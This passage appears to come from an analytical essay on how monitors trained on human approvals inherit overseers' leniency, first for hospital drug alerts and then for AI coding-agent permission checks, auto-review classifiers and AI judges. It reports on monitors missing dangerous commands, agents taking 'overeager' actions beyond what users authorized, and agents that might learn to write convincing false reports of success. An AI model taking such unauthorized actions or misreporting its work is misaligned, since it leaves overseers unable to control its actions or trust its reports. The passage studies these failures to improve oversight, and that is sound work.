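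The increase in the override rate depended most on the range of drugs a doctor prescribed and the number of alerts the doctor received. After adjustment for other factors, the rate rose 2.3 to 3.6 points less among doctors who prescribed a wider range of drugs than among the quarter who prescribed the narrowest. It rose 3.3 points more among the quarter who received the most alerts than among the quarter who received the fewest. Compared with internal medicine, it rose 1.7 points less among surgeons and 1.6 points more in the remaining specialties. Compared with faculty, it rose 0.5 points more among fellows and 0.2 points more among trainees. The paper reports very narrow margins of error, apparently because the analysis treated each alert as separate evidence. Individual doctors varied so much that a half-point gap between about 170 fellows and 370 faculty could easily be chance.

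This is direct evidence that overseers' behavior can change within 18 months, but not that their standards fell. Cha and colleagues didn't assess whether the overrides were appropriate. Alerts also became more frequent after the first year, so doctors may have been reacting to a larger number of poor alerts. Retraining can't explain the rise in overrides, because the alerts came from a commercial rule database that didn't learn from the doctors' responses.

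A model trained on these responses could turn the gradual rise in overrides into the sudden loss of an alert. Suppose a hospital silences any type of alert that the model predicts doctors will override more than 65 percent of the time. A type they override 62 percent of the time stays on. If that rate rises by 4.9 points and the model is retrained on the newer data, the hospital silences the alert completely, including in the third of cases where doctors still responded.

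Override rates don't always rise. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers a warning for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of certain painkillers. Doctors overrode 40 percent of these alerts in 2020, 34 percent in 2022 and 40 percent in 2024, with no significant change over time. The low number of alerts, 2,361 in five years, may have helped keep the rate steady. Doctors also seem to have had a consistent reason for overriding, since they dismissed 60 percent of alerts for patients who had taken such a painkiller before but only about 4 percent for other patients. For allergy alerts, however, *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* cites research by Topaz and colleagues in which doctors overrode 86.3 percent and the rate rose over time.

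### Models that predict overrides

Poly and colleagues built their model at a teaching hospital in Taiwan. Between August 2018 and May 2019, alerts fired for about 9,200 prescriptions, roughly 3 percent of the total. Removing repeats for the same patient, diagnosis and drug left 6,453. The inputs were mainly the patient's sex and codes for the diagnosis, the drug, the department and the individual doctor. The label was whether the doctor accepted or rejected the alert. The researchers trained several types of model on 60 percent of the data, tuned them on 20 percent, and tested them on the rest.

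The best model, a neural network, had an AUC of 0.94. The paper gives the model's accuracy as 0.85 in the summary and 0.885 in the results. These figures measure how well the model predicted what doctors did. The study does not report checking whether the doctors were right to reject the alerts.

The researchers plan to show an alert only if the model expects the doctor to accept it. Otherwise the software would show nothing or a less intrusive message, and the doctor would receive a weekly email about the alerts. The email is a safeguard, but it could arrive days after the patient had started taking the drug. The model would also hide about 13 percent of the alerts that doctors would have accepted. Hiding them would immediately change what doctors prescribe, even if every past override had been correct.

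Because the doctor's identity is an input, the model can learn each doctor's own tolerance. If one doctor habitually ignores warnings about a drug and a colleague heeds them, the model can learn to silence the warning only for the first, who may need it most. The inputs don't include laboratory results or the patient's other drugs, so the model has little else to base its predictions on. An earlier study, *Chronology of prescribing error during the hospital stay*, used a decision tree to predict which of pharmacists' alerts doctors would override, and the most informative feature was the ward.

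A larger model from 2022 used a more cautious cutoff. *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts* (Graafsma, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) describes how its developers, at a US university hospital, used 3.48 million alerts and required the model to keep at least 99 percent of those that doctors responded to. The best version could still remove 54 percent of all alerts. Of every 1,000 alerts, it would show 460, and doctors would respond to about 87 of those. The cutoff protects nearly every alert that doctors had responded to, but it does not protect useful alerts that they had wrongly dismissed.

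Graafsma and colleagues reviewed ten studies of AI for drug alerts, published up to 2022. Hospitals were using only two of the systems, and both predict prescribing errors, not doctors' responses to alerts. The review therefore contains no patient outcomes from a working filter trained on overrides. None of the ten studies tested its system at an outside institution. Alruwaili, Paul-Chima and Nneoma judged in *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) that single-site studies still dominated research on AI-based decision support, although their literature search ended in March 2024.

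### Weighting clinicians by skill

*Learning from Disagreement*, a newer paper by Singh, Gupta and colleagues at the company Altitude (2026), proposes a way to learn from overrides without copying all of them. It considers software that recommends treatments for chronic disease, where an override withholds a treatment rather than letting one through, as overriding a drug alert does. In its example, 35 of 50 clinicians decline to start a recommended heart failure drug because they lack experience with it. A simple model would treat the recommendation as bad and stop making it, a failure the paper calls suppression bias.

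Their remedy is to give more weight to clinicians with more skill in the relevant field. A clinician's weight is

*β*₀ + *β*₁*κ*,

where *κ* is estimated skill from 0 to 1, *β*₀ is a baseline weight and *β*₁ sets how much skill matters. Suppose the 35 who decline have a skill of 0.2, the other 15 have a skill of 0.9, and *β*₁ is 1. If the decisions are treated as weighted votes and *β*₀ is 0.1, the 15 win by 15 to 10.5. With a *β*₀ of 0.5, they lose by 21 to 24.5, so the remedy depends on a number that the developer has to choose.

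Estimating skill is harder because the method rates clinicians by how well the current model predicts their decisions. If the model has already learned the majority's habit, the majority may look skilled. Singh and colleagues recognize this circularity and propose rejecting any model whose preferred actions are associated with worse patient outcomes. They also warn that if the most skilled clinicians share a bias, the weighting will amplify it. Nobody can override a recommendation that the software no longer makes, which they call the "no-self-correction problem." The same loop hides the hypothetical bank's dropped alerts. They have not yet published test results.

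### Whether the overrides were right

In a separate paper, the Taiwanese team reviewed 23 studies of overrides, most of which had clinicians or pharmacists judge whether a sample was appropriate. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found large differences between types of alert. In the individual studies they list, reviewers approved of 83 to 100 percent of overridden allergy alerts and 82 to 98 percent of overridden warnings about duplicate drugs. The range was 44 to 89 percent for doses, 12 to 88 percent for kidney function, 14 to 57 percent for drugs risky in old age, and 0 to 84 percent for drug interactions. (The review's summary gives slightly different ranges for some types.)

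Doctors are therefore more lenient with some types of alert than others, and those types differ between hospitals. At the two Saudi hospitals, reviewers judged allergy alerts to be among those most often overridden inappropriately, the reverse of the usual finding. A developer can't assume that a type of alert is safe to silence just because doctors at another hospital were right to ignore it.

Outcomes also give the reviewers' judgments some support. In one intensive care study, harm or potential harm from drugs followed 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 of every 100 appropriate ones. Still, more than four in five inappropriate overrides had no recorded harm or potential harm, so a doctor would often have seen the patient do well, much as NASA's managers saw shuttles return safely with damaged O-rings.

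### What a perfect predictor would silence

Suppose a model predicts overrides perfectly and a hospital silences every alert that doctors would have overridden. The number of useful alerts lost per 1,000 is

1,000 × override rate × share of overrides that were inappropriate.

The table applies this to two studies from Poly and colleagues' review, one of outpatients and one of intensive care. An alert counts as useful if reviewers judged the override inappropriate.

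| Alert type and setting | Overridden | Overrides judged inappropriate | Useful alerts silenced per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy, outpatients | 77.4% | 8% | 62 |
| Allergy, intensive care | 83.6% | 16.6% | 139 |
| Drug interaction, outpatients | 60.2% | 88% | 530 |
| Drug interaction, intensive care | 91.9% | 18% | 165 |
| Kidney function, outpatients | 78.0% | 88% | 686 |
| Kidney function, intensive care | 97.1% | 12.5% | 121 |

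The override rate is a poor guide to how many useful alerts would be lost by silencing them. Intensive care doctors overrode nearly all kidney alerts, but silencing those would lose far fewer useful alerts than doing the same in the outpatient clinics, where doctors overrode alerts less often but were usually wrong when they did.

The Seoul chart review allows a fuller calculation because its reviewers also judged the alerts that doctors heeded. If its 382 alerts are scaled up to 1,000, doctors overrode 929 and heeded 71. About 73 of the 1,000 were useful, of which doctors overrode 39 and heeded 34. A filter that perfectly predicted overrides and hid those alerts would therefore remove more than half of the useful ones. It would still look like a great success, because the share of displayed alerts that were useful would rise from 7 to 48 percent.

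These figures are rough. Park, Chae and colleagues drew their sample from 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, and left out interaction alerts. The three reviewers agreed only moderately on which alerts were relevant.

The result also depends on the wider definition of an override. Of the 200 alerts the log recorded as overridden, 14 were relevant, as were 14 of the 182 others. A model that perfectly predicted the log's labels would therefore have been little better than chance at finding useless alerts. With repeat prescriptions counted as overrides, 4 percent of overridden alerts were relevant, compared with 48 percent of the rest. Some of this difference may come from the reviewers' definition of relevance, which included whether the alert had helped the doctor.

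### What an ignored alert can still do

If these models silenced the 39 useful alerts, no prescriptions would change that day, since the doctors would have overridden the alerts anyway. But it would do harm later, because doctors who join the hospital would never see the warning and current ones would have no chance to change their minds about it.

An alert may also affect prescriptions other than the one that triggered it. Shao and colleagues randomly assigned about 1,700 doctors on India's largest electronic record platform either to see inline warnings about the most serious drug interactions or to a control group. Doctors could ignore the warnings. Across 2.81 million prescriptions, those who saw them made 8.6 percent fewer interaction errors than the control group. At first, the improvement came mainly from doctors removing a drug after a warning. Over time, they increasingly avoided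 the combinations in the first place, and they also made fewer errors of kinds they had not made before.

A doctor might override a warning because the patient is already stable on both drugs, then remember the warning when choosing a drug for the next patient. A log that records one response to each alert misses this later effect. If the effect is common, some alerts labeled as failures are useful, and a filter trained on those labels would remove them.

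### When fewer alerts help

The case for silencing alerts is strong because most of them are poor, and some are broken. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a suicide-risk alert that fired because a patient's general problem list included a diagnosis such as depression, regardless of why the patient had been admitted. In Alabama, 70 percent of allergy alerts concerned a drug the patient had already received, and for 52 percent of all alerts the patient had received it after the allergy was recorded.

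Bad alerts may also cause doctors to miss good ones. Shao and colleagues cite research in which the override rate rose by 1 percent for every additional 100 alerts. In Seoul, too, overrides rose most among the doctors who received the most alerts. If receiving many alerts makes doctors careless, a filter that removes bad alerts could make them more attentive to the rest.

The best evidence for this comes from a randomized trial in intensive care units, summarized in *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients*. The units showed only interaction alerts that were highly relevant to intensive care. Among 9,887 patients, doctors gave 12 to 14 percent fewer high-risk drug combinations. Stays in intensive care became shorter, and staff properly monitored more of the risky combinations they did give. But the hospitals selected alerts for clinical relevance, not for how often doctors had accepted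 them, so the trial supports showing fewer alerts but not using overrides to choose them.

Masud and colleagues likewise propose using the patient's history instead of the doctor's response. Their software would suppress an allergy alert if the patient had apparently taken the drug safely before, except for drugs that can cause a reaction even after earlier safe use. They warn that models relying on users' responses may perpetuate poor decisions. Their method has a similar weakness, since a past dose without a recorded reaction doesn't prove that the patient tolerated it.

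Systems that flag unusual prescriptions have produced alerts that doctors accept more often. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* reports on MedGuard, which raised alerts for 2.28 percent of 438,596 prescriptions. Doctors accepted 56.55 percent of the alerts, although acceptance could mean adding a missing diagnosis to the record instead of changing the drug. MedGuard doesn't need to learn from overrides, but if it learns what is normal from past prescriptions, it would classify a risky habit that most doctors share as normal.

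High acceptance can also hide how much a system misses. At Sheba Medical Center in Israel, a system called MedAware raised alerts for 0.4 percent of prescriptions, compared with 37.1 percent for the older rules. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* credits it with over eight times as many prescribing changes. That appears to be a rate per alert, since Graafsma and colleagues' review gives 43 percent for MedAware and 5.3 percent for the older system. Per 1,000 prescriptions, the older rules would have produced about 20 changes from 371 alerts, and MedAware about 2 from 4. A hospital could run both, and MedAware also catches problems that develop after the doctor has prescribed a drug. But the comparison doesn't show that replacing the old alerts would make patients safer.

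### Separating restored attention from inherited tolerance

Filtering can restore doctors' attention only to the alerts that remain. In the Seoul example, the perfect predictor shows 34 useful alerts per 1,000, and doctors already heed all of them, so more attention would not help. The cautious model from 2022 would silence only about 59 percent of the alerts that doctors override. If it silenced the wrongly overridden ones at the same rate, it would hide 23 of Seoul's 39 and leave 16. Fully attentive doctors could then heed 50 useful alerts instead of 34. If experts removed only irrelevant alerts, fully attentive doctors could heed all 73.

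A trial could measure how much of that improvement happens. Hospitals could randomly assign wards to keep all their alerts, use a filter trained on overrides, or use one designed by experts. On every ward, the original rules would keep running in the background and record the orders they flag. Reviewers would judge a random sample of those orders without knowing which wards they came from. If silencing bad alerts restores attention, doctors on the filtered wards should respond to more of the useful alerts they still see. If the filter has inherited tolerance, more orders of the kind whose alerts it hides should go uncorrected, especially as new doctors arrive. The hospitals would need to count injuries from drugs. The trial would also need to run through several retrainings, because simulations of clinical models suggest early results can be misleading.

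An easier test could help explain why doctors overrode the alerts. The software could show a random one in twenty of the alerts it would normally hide. If doctors, who now see far fewer alerts, accept these more often than they used to, many of the original overrides probably came from overload, and the filter mistook them for evidence that the alerts weren't useful. If doctors still reject them, the alerts may be poor or the doctors may share a bad habit, and only a review of the patients' charts could distinguish the two.

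## Approval of AI agents' actions

AI agents that write software interrupt their users much as drug alerts interrupt doctors. To fix a bug, a coding agent may need to run commands, edit files or install packages, and many products ask the user to approve or deny such actions first. A company could record these decisions and train a monitor to make them in the users' place, which would make the users the monitor's overseers.

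### What an approval log would contain

Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked for permission by default. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97 percent of these prompts but rejected 39 percent of the agent's plans. Neither figure measures how careful users were, since most commands are harmless and a user may reject a plan simply because they prefer a different design.

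Anthropic therefore tested whether people notice a dangerous command. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers to work in a coding environment built for the study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. They rejected 143 of the commands, or 13.6 percent. Auto mode, Anthropic's automatic check, blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

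| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers caught about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Habituation or fatigue could explain the decline, but most of the tolerance was there from the start. Developers working on real projects might be more careful than the testers, who had no code of their own at risk, or less careful, since nobody is evaluating them.

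Developers describe their own reviewing more favorably. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, about 48 percent said they read the requests carefully, 34 percent said they skim them, and 21 percent said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after the requests kept looking similar.

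The survey also suggests that leniency depends on the kind of request. About 77 percent of respondents said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64 percent said they look harder at requests they didn't expect. If they do, dangerous actions should be approved most often when they look routine.

### What a monitor would learn from the clicks

If a developer trained a monitor on the testers' clicks, about 86 percent of the dangerous commands would be labeled "acceptable". This is a calculation, not an experimental result. By the label formula, an ideal model would give a clearly dangerous command a score of 0.136. If the testers rejected 3 percent of harmless commands, the rate at which users reject prompts in general, harmless commands would score 0.03.

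A monitor with a cutoff of 0.5 would flag nothing, but lowering the cutoff to 0.1 would make it flag every command of the dangerous kind, even though the testers whose decisions it learned from had caught fewer than one in seven. The lower cutoff works only if the testers were about equally lenient towards every kind of danger, which can't be determined from the overall figure. It also depends on when the testers made their decisions. If the training data came only from late in long sessions, dangerous commands would score 0.05 and harmless ones 0.03, and a real model could easily confuse the two.

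A log from ordinary use would be harder to learn from, because dangerous commands are much rarer there than in the experiment. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 commands are dangerous. Users who behave like the testers reject 14 of the 100. If they also reject 3 percent of the other 99,900, the log contains about 3,000 rejections unrelated to danger. Users may have wanted a different approach or changed their minds about the task. A model trained to predict rejections would mostly learn to predict the ones made for reasons like these.

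### Monitors that learn from users' decisions

Salerno and colleagues warn designers of adaptive permission systems not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline. Researchers have nevertheless built systems that predict permissions from past decisions.

In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether a user would let an agent share personal data, such as a passport number for a flight booking. They recruited 205 people to train an imaginary assistant. Each person answered 20 questions about data requests, and for each piece of data chose to share it always, share it this once, refuse this once, or never share it. The researchers used only the "always" and "never" answers as labels. After exclusions, they had 7,563 decisions from 181 people, and 69 percent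 of those decisions allowed sharing.

Their system combines collaborative filtering with a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini. Collaborative filtering, which online shops use to recommend products, finds people who have answered similarly to the user and predicts that the user will agree with them. The system puts the most confident of these predictions into a prompt for the language model, along with the user's own past decisions, age range, education and attitudes to privacy. The model then predicts whether the user would allow the request. Users' past approvals therefore shape the model's answers without anyone retraining it.

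On questions held back for testing, the system was right 85.1 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent if it had allowed everything. Without any record of the user's own decisions, it was right 66.9 percent of the time, slightly worse than allowing everything. When it answered only the requests where it was most confident, about a quarter of the total, it was right 94.4 percent of the time.

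"Right" here means that the system agreed with the user. If a user would always share a detail that the task doesn't require, and the system predicts this, the prediction counts as a success. Some of Wu and colleagues' questions included data the agent didn't need, and 97 percent of participants shared more than necessary at least once. Participants shared unneeded data 78 percent of the time when they thought the agent needed it, and 38 percent of the time when they realized it didn't.

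The researchers apparently left the unneeded data out when they trained and tested the system. If so, the 85.1 percent doesn't show whether it would copy this habit. The system allowed 15 percent of the requests that users had refused and refused 15 percent of those they had allowed. It was far stricter than users about payment details, refusing 87.5 percent of the requests they had allowed.

Collaborative filtering could also spread tolerance from one person to another. The language model tended to follow the filter's suggestions even when they were wrong, so a cautious newcomer might receive the permissions of careless people with a similar profile. It is debatable whether this breaks any standard for personal data, since people may share their own details as they like, but a programmer who approves a command on an employer's servers has less freedom.

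*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) describes a research prototype that may be the closest system to a monitor trained on approvals of a coding agent's actions. The prototype is a coding agent with a small classifier that decides when to consult the developer. The classifier is a logistic regression with 13 inputs, including the size of a change, how much it could affect, and how often the developer has approved or denied similar actions. It updates after every decision. For example, five approvals of changes to a minor file make the agent less likely to ask about that file in future sessions, while three denials on a more sensitive file make it more likely to ask.

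If the score is high enough, the action goes ahead without a separate decision by the developer and appears only in a summary at the end of the session. The classifier then receives no new label unless the developer reads the summary and objects. Hedwig has several safeguards against growing too lenient. Developers can set hard limits that approvals never loosen, and they can revoke a learned preference. It also runs the project's tests and records how carefully developers review changes, which could help it discount approvals given without reading.

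Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig on two invented developers, one cautious and one permissive. They gave it 20 synthetic decisions from each, repeated three times, then had it complete the same two programming tasks. It asked about six of 11 operations after learning from the cautious developer and four after learning from the permissive one. Only the approvals differed, so the test demonstrates inheritance, though it was small and artificial. Hedwig's design limited the effect, because it always asks about certain changes. An AI judge that had read the permissive developer's preferences rated all four questions Hedwig asked after learning from that developer as unnecessary.

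In the same test, Hedwig inferred that a developer prefers fewer questions if the developer's approval rate was at least 90 percent. Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of prompts, so a typical user would pass that threshold whether or not they read what they approve.

### Monitors that follow written rules

No company appears to have said publicly that it trains its agents' monitors on users' approvals. The main commercial products instead use language models that follow written instructions. OpenAI publishes the policy that Auto-review applies in Codex, its coding agent, and customers can edit the policy. Cursor's Auto-review Run Mode uses a classifier, and users can also give it their own instructions.

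Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the most detail. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, run immediately. So do edits inside the project folder, because the user can inspect and undo them later. Most other actions go to the classifier, a language model whose prompt contains more than twenty rules for blocking actions such as mass deletion, sending private data outside, and switching off logging. The prompt also includes exceptions, such as installing packages that the project already declares, and instructions for judging whether the user authorized an action.

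The classifier works in two stages. The first is told to lean towards blocking and gives a quick yes or no. If it flags an action, the second stage reviews the same material and reasons before deciding. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent is given the reason and tries another approach. The user has to step in only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

This design applies the written standard directly, so users' bad habits can't enter through training labels. Developers can also correct the classifier by editing its instructions or supplying more information. After the safety company Apollo Research found attacks that auto mode missed, Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by adding information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. The miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent.

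Results from real use also favour auto mode, though less conclusively than the experiment with testers. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026. A serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of the auto mode sessions. A model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

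Automatic review also changes what future logs contain. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that newer versions start in auto mode on every plan. As more people use auto mode, Anthropic will record fewer human decisions about individual actions, and many of the remaining decisions will come from sessions in which the classifier has already blocked several actions.

### How tolerance enters without training

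In tests that Anthropic published in March 2026, auto mode let through 17 percent of 52 real "overeager" actions, in which an agent had tried to help but went beyond what the user authorized. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it took a request such as "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission to overwrite the shared history. In other cases, it treated the user's earlier approval of a similar action as a precedent, as NASA had done with its earlier acceptance of damage to the shuttle.

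The second stage made this problem worse. The first stage alone missed 6.6 percent of the overeager actions and blocked 8.5 percent of ordinary ones. Adding the reasoning stage cut these false alarms to 0.4 percent but raised the misses to 17 percent. A model that reasons about context can find both good and bad grounds for allowing an action. Anthropic reported that it tried different instructions to fix the misreading of consent but found none whose benefits outweighed their drawbacks.

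The 52 actions may not be representative. Anthropic collected them from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. If employees approved a kind of dangerous action and nobody noticed later, the test doesn't include it. The 17 percent figure is therefore weak evidence about dangers that Anthropic's own staff had learned to accept.

More precise instructions from users could reduce the ambiguity. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) defines, for each test task, the set of files, services and other targets that the agent may modify. An action is authorized if all the targets it names are in that set, regardless of what a user or checker decided. By this standard, "clean up the PR" would not authorize changes to anything outside the set. Anthropic has taken a blunter approach to sending code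 or secrets to outside destinations. Auto mode should now refuse to do this even if the user asks, so an earlier approval can't count as consent.

A monitor can also become more tolerant because of how a company evaluates it. OpenAI measured the usability of Auto-review by how often it accepted requests that users had approved, using a sample of internal sessions from March 2026. This is a sensible way to find needless interruptions if users approve carefully. But auto mode blocked 800 of the 910 dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers had approved, and this measure would count all 800 blocks as failures. A developer who rewrote the policy to improve the score would make the monitor more lenient without training it on any approvals.

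OpenAI evaluated safety separately, on partly synthetic data, because its internal traffic contains too few examples of rare dangers. Such an evaluation can reveal that a monitor has become less strict, but only about the kinds of danger that someone thought to include.

### Approvals that become settings

Users can also tell Claude Code to stop asking about a type of command. This saves their approval as an allow-rule, which stays in effect even after they have forgotten why they made it. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written such a rule for shell commands. Five percent allowed any shell command, and another 43 percent allowed anything run through a programming language such as Python, which is almost equivalent because a Python script can do nearly anything a shell command can. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage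 points every five weeks.

This growth is one of the few measured trends in the approval of agents' actions. It shows that users were handing over more decisions, but not that they had become more tolerant of danger. Some may have been working in an isolated environment where little could go wrong, and others may have been tired of clicking to approve each action.

Anthropic's auto mode suspends allow-rules broad enough to run arbitrary code, because otherwise the commands most able to cause damage would bypass its classifier. It keeps narrow allow-rules, such as permission to run a code formatter. Anthropic acknowledges that its list of broad rules will always be incomplete. The suspended rules stay in the user's settings and apply again when the user leaves auto mode. According to Anthropic's documentation, rules that deny an action or always require a prompt still apply in auto mode, before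 the classifier runs. Cursor, by contrast, runs commands on the user's allowlist immediately.

An approval that stays in effect does less harm if people can find and withdraw it. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) surveyed 21 research papers and open-source systems and five commercial agents. Most of the commercial agents let users change earlier permissions, but few of the research systems did.

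### Asking less often

Users might write better rules in advance, away from the pressure of a task. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or denied every action. In the second, a language model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The third group wrote rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

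| | Approve every action | Automatic review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Unrequested actions approved when prompted | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The group with written rules blocked actions least often. After adjustment, its blocking rate was 20 percentage points lower than in the group asked to approve every action and 14.5 points lower than in the automatic review group, although the second difference wasn't reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions when the agent was about to act. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. For instance, 74 percent of those asked let the agent read private messages, compared with 35 percent in the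 group asked to approve every action.

Selection could explain part of this gap, because people who chose "never" for a category got no prompts about it, leaving more permissive people to answer. But selection can't explain why more unrequested actions went ahead overall. Perhaps people who had written rules felt protected and relaxed. Yan also added participants to this group after random assignment ended, so the groups may not have been fully comparable.

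In this group, the automatic reviewer had referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who approved 46 percent of them, so the leniency came entirely from people. If a developer retrained the reviewer using these approvals as corrections, the reviewer would learn to stop referring such actions. Some of the approvals were probably sincere, however. Most people in every group let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which the task hadn't requested but a traveller might welcome.

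Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, uses a simulation to argue that asking a reviewer about fewer actions can be safer. The simulated reviewer judges perfectly up to some capacity, such as 25 requests. Each further request lowers the reviewer's reliability by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20 percent. Turan applied this to 125 actions of a coding agent, 83 of them risky enough to need approval or blocking. When the monitor referred every action to the reviewer, 57 percent of the risky ones got through, compared with 42 percent when it referred 64 percent of actions. When it referred even fewer, more risky actions got through without review.

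Referring everything to the reviewer would also produce poor training data. With a capacity of 25, the simulated reviewer makes nearly half of the 125 decisions at its lowest reliability, and the log records them just like the careful ones.

The result follows from an assumed decline in attention, which Turan did not measure in people. Yan's experiment gives little support for this assumption, since participants who saw 10 or 11 prompts were no stricter than those who saw 18, though such short sessions may not have tired anyone. The simulation also assumes a more reliable reviewer than Anthropic's testers, who missed 83 percent of dangerous commands early in a session, when Turan's reviewer would have missed none. If people are that unreliable when fresh, asking for their approval less often can't help much by itself.

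Even an attentive reviewer needs a clear idea of what counts as risky. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes. The cautious one labeled 45 of the 125 actions safe, and the pragmatic one labeled 87 safe. A developer who writes "block risky actions" still has to choose between such standards.

### AI judges that accept failures

Companies also use AI judges to decide whether an agent completed its task, and these verdicts can become rewards in the agent's training. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models as judges of agents that operate computers and phones by clicking and typing. Three people independently labeled each of 1,019 recorded attempts, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. About 57 percent of the attempts had failed.

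Across all the judges, accepting a failure was three times as common as rejecting a success. For the strongest judges, the ratio was about two to one. Claude Opus 4.8, the most accurate, accepted 11 percent of the failed attempts. GPT-4o accepted 31 percent of them but rejected only 3 percent of the successes. A few judges were more likely to reject a success than to accept a failure. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, rejected 19 percent of successes and accepted 13 percent of failures.

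The judges relied heavily on the agent's own account. They received its last few screenshots and a written record of its actions and reasoning. When the researchers removed the written record, 23 percent of verdicts changed, compared with 5 to 7 percent when they changed the screenshots. An agent that wrongly reports success can easily mislead a judge that relies on the text. Anthropic had designed auto mode with this risk in mind. Its classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but none of the agent's explanations. It performed worse in tests when it also received the explanations and command results.

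Judging whether a task is complete differs from judging whether an action is allowed, but the finding matters for any test of whether monitors inherit their overseers' tolerance. The judges were lenient even though their instructions set a strict standard and they had seen no log of past approvals. Human ratings in the models' earlier training may have contributed, but over-reliance on the agent's text is enough to explain much of the leniency. A monitor that passes too many violations therefore may not have learned this from its overseers. If developers use such verdicts as rewards, agents may learn to write convincing reports of success, much as Mitchell and colleagues fear agents will learn to win approval from tired users.

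Sun and colleagues also trained two AI judges on labels from other AI judges. They kept only attempts on which several strong judges agreed almost unanimously, then added a second stage of training aimed at false claims of success. The larger model accepted 14 percent of failures and rejected 15 percent of successes, so it had lost most of the leniency common among AI judges. On a set of especially deceptive attempts, however, it accepted 40 percent of the failures, compared with 30 percent for Claude Opus 4.8.

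## Measuring and correcting inherited tolerance

Developers usually test a model on examples they held back from training. If those examples come from the same decision log, a monitor scores well by sharing the overseers' tolerance. Suppose overseers reviewed 100,500 items, correctly rejected 500 violations and approved the rest, including another 3,000 violations. Monitor A copies the overseers exactly. Monitor B applies the written standard perfectly and flags all 3,500 violations. Monitor A gets a perfect score against the log, while monitor B seems to raise 3,000 false alarms. Only 14 percent of monitor B's flags look correct, so most developers would choose monitor A.

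The developer would probably use the same log to choose features, decide when to stop training and set the cutoff, and each time would favor the option that agrees better with the overseers. More held-out data would make the comparison more precise but wouldn't change the result. Someone has to recheck items that overseers approved to find out that monitor B is better.

### Auditing approved items

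Outside an invented example, nobody knows how many violations the overseers approved, but an audit can estimate the number. The company draws 1,000 of the 100,000 approved items at random and asks auditors to judge each one against the written standard, without seeing the monitor's score or the original decision. If they find 30 violations, or 3 percent, the overseers probably approved about 3,000 in all. The 95 percent confidence interval for the share is

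0.03 ± 1.96 × √(0.03 × 0.97 / 1,000),

which is 1.94 to 4.06 percent, or roughly 1,940 to 4,060 violations. With 500 correct rejections on record, the overseers caught about 500 of 3,500 violations, a catch rate of 14 percent, with a range of 11 to 20 percent. To halve the width of the interval, the company would have to audit four times as many items.

The same sample can show whether the monitor inherited the tolerance. Suppose the monitor flags 450 of the 500 violations that overseers rejected, but only 3 of the 30 that the auditors found. Those 30 represent about 3,000 violations, and the 3 represent about 300, so the monitor catches about 750 of 3,500, or 21 percent. A test against the log would have put its catch rate at 90 percent.

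Small errors by the auditors matter a lot when violations are rare. If they wrongly mark 1 percent of the 970 acceptable items as violations, they add about 10 to the count and raise the estimate by a third. If they instead miss a quarter of the violations, there were actually 40, not the 30 they found. A second auditor should therefore recheck every item marked as a violation and some of those marked acceptable. The company also needs to check the 500 rejections, because an item that overseers rejected needlessly shouldn't count as a caught violation.

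### Sampling by type of item

An overall catch rate of 14 percent could reflect leniency that is uniform or that varies by type of item. To find out which, the company can divide the approved items into types and audit enough of each to compare them. In the table, the items are a bank's transfers. The auditors take 500 from firms that, like the import firm, send money abroad the day after receiving it, and 500 from all other firms.

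| | Sent abroad next day | All other transfers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 5,000 | 95,000 | 100,000 |
| Audited | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Violations found | 205 | 5 | 210 |
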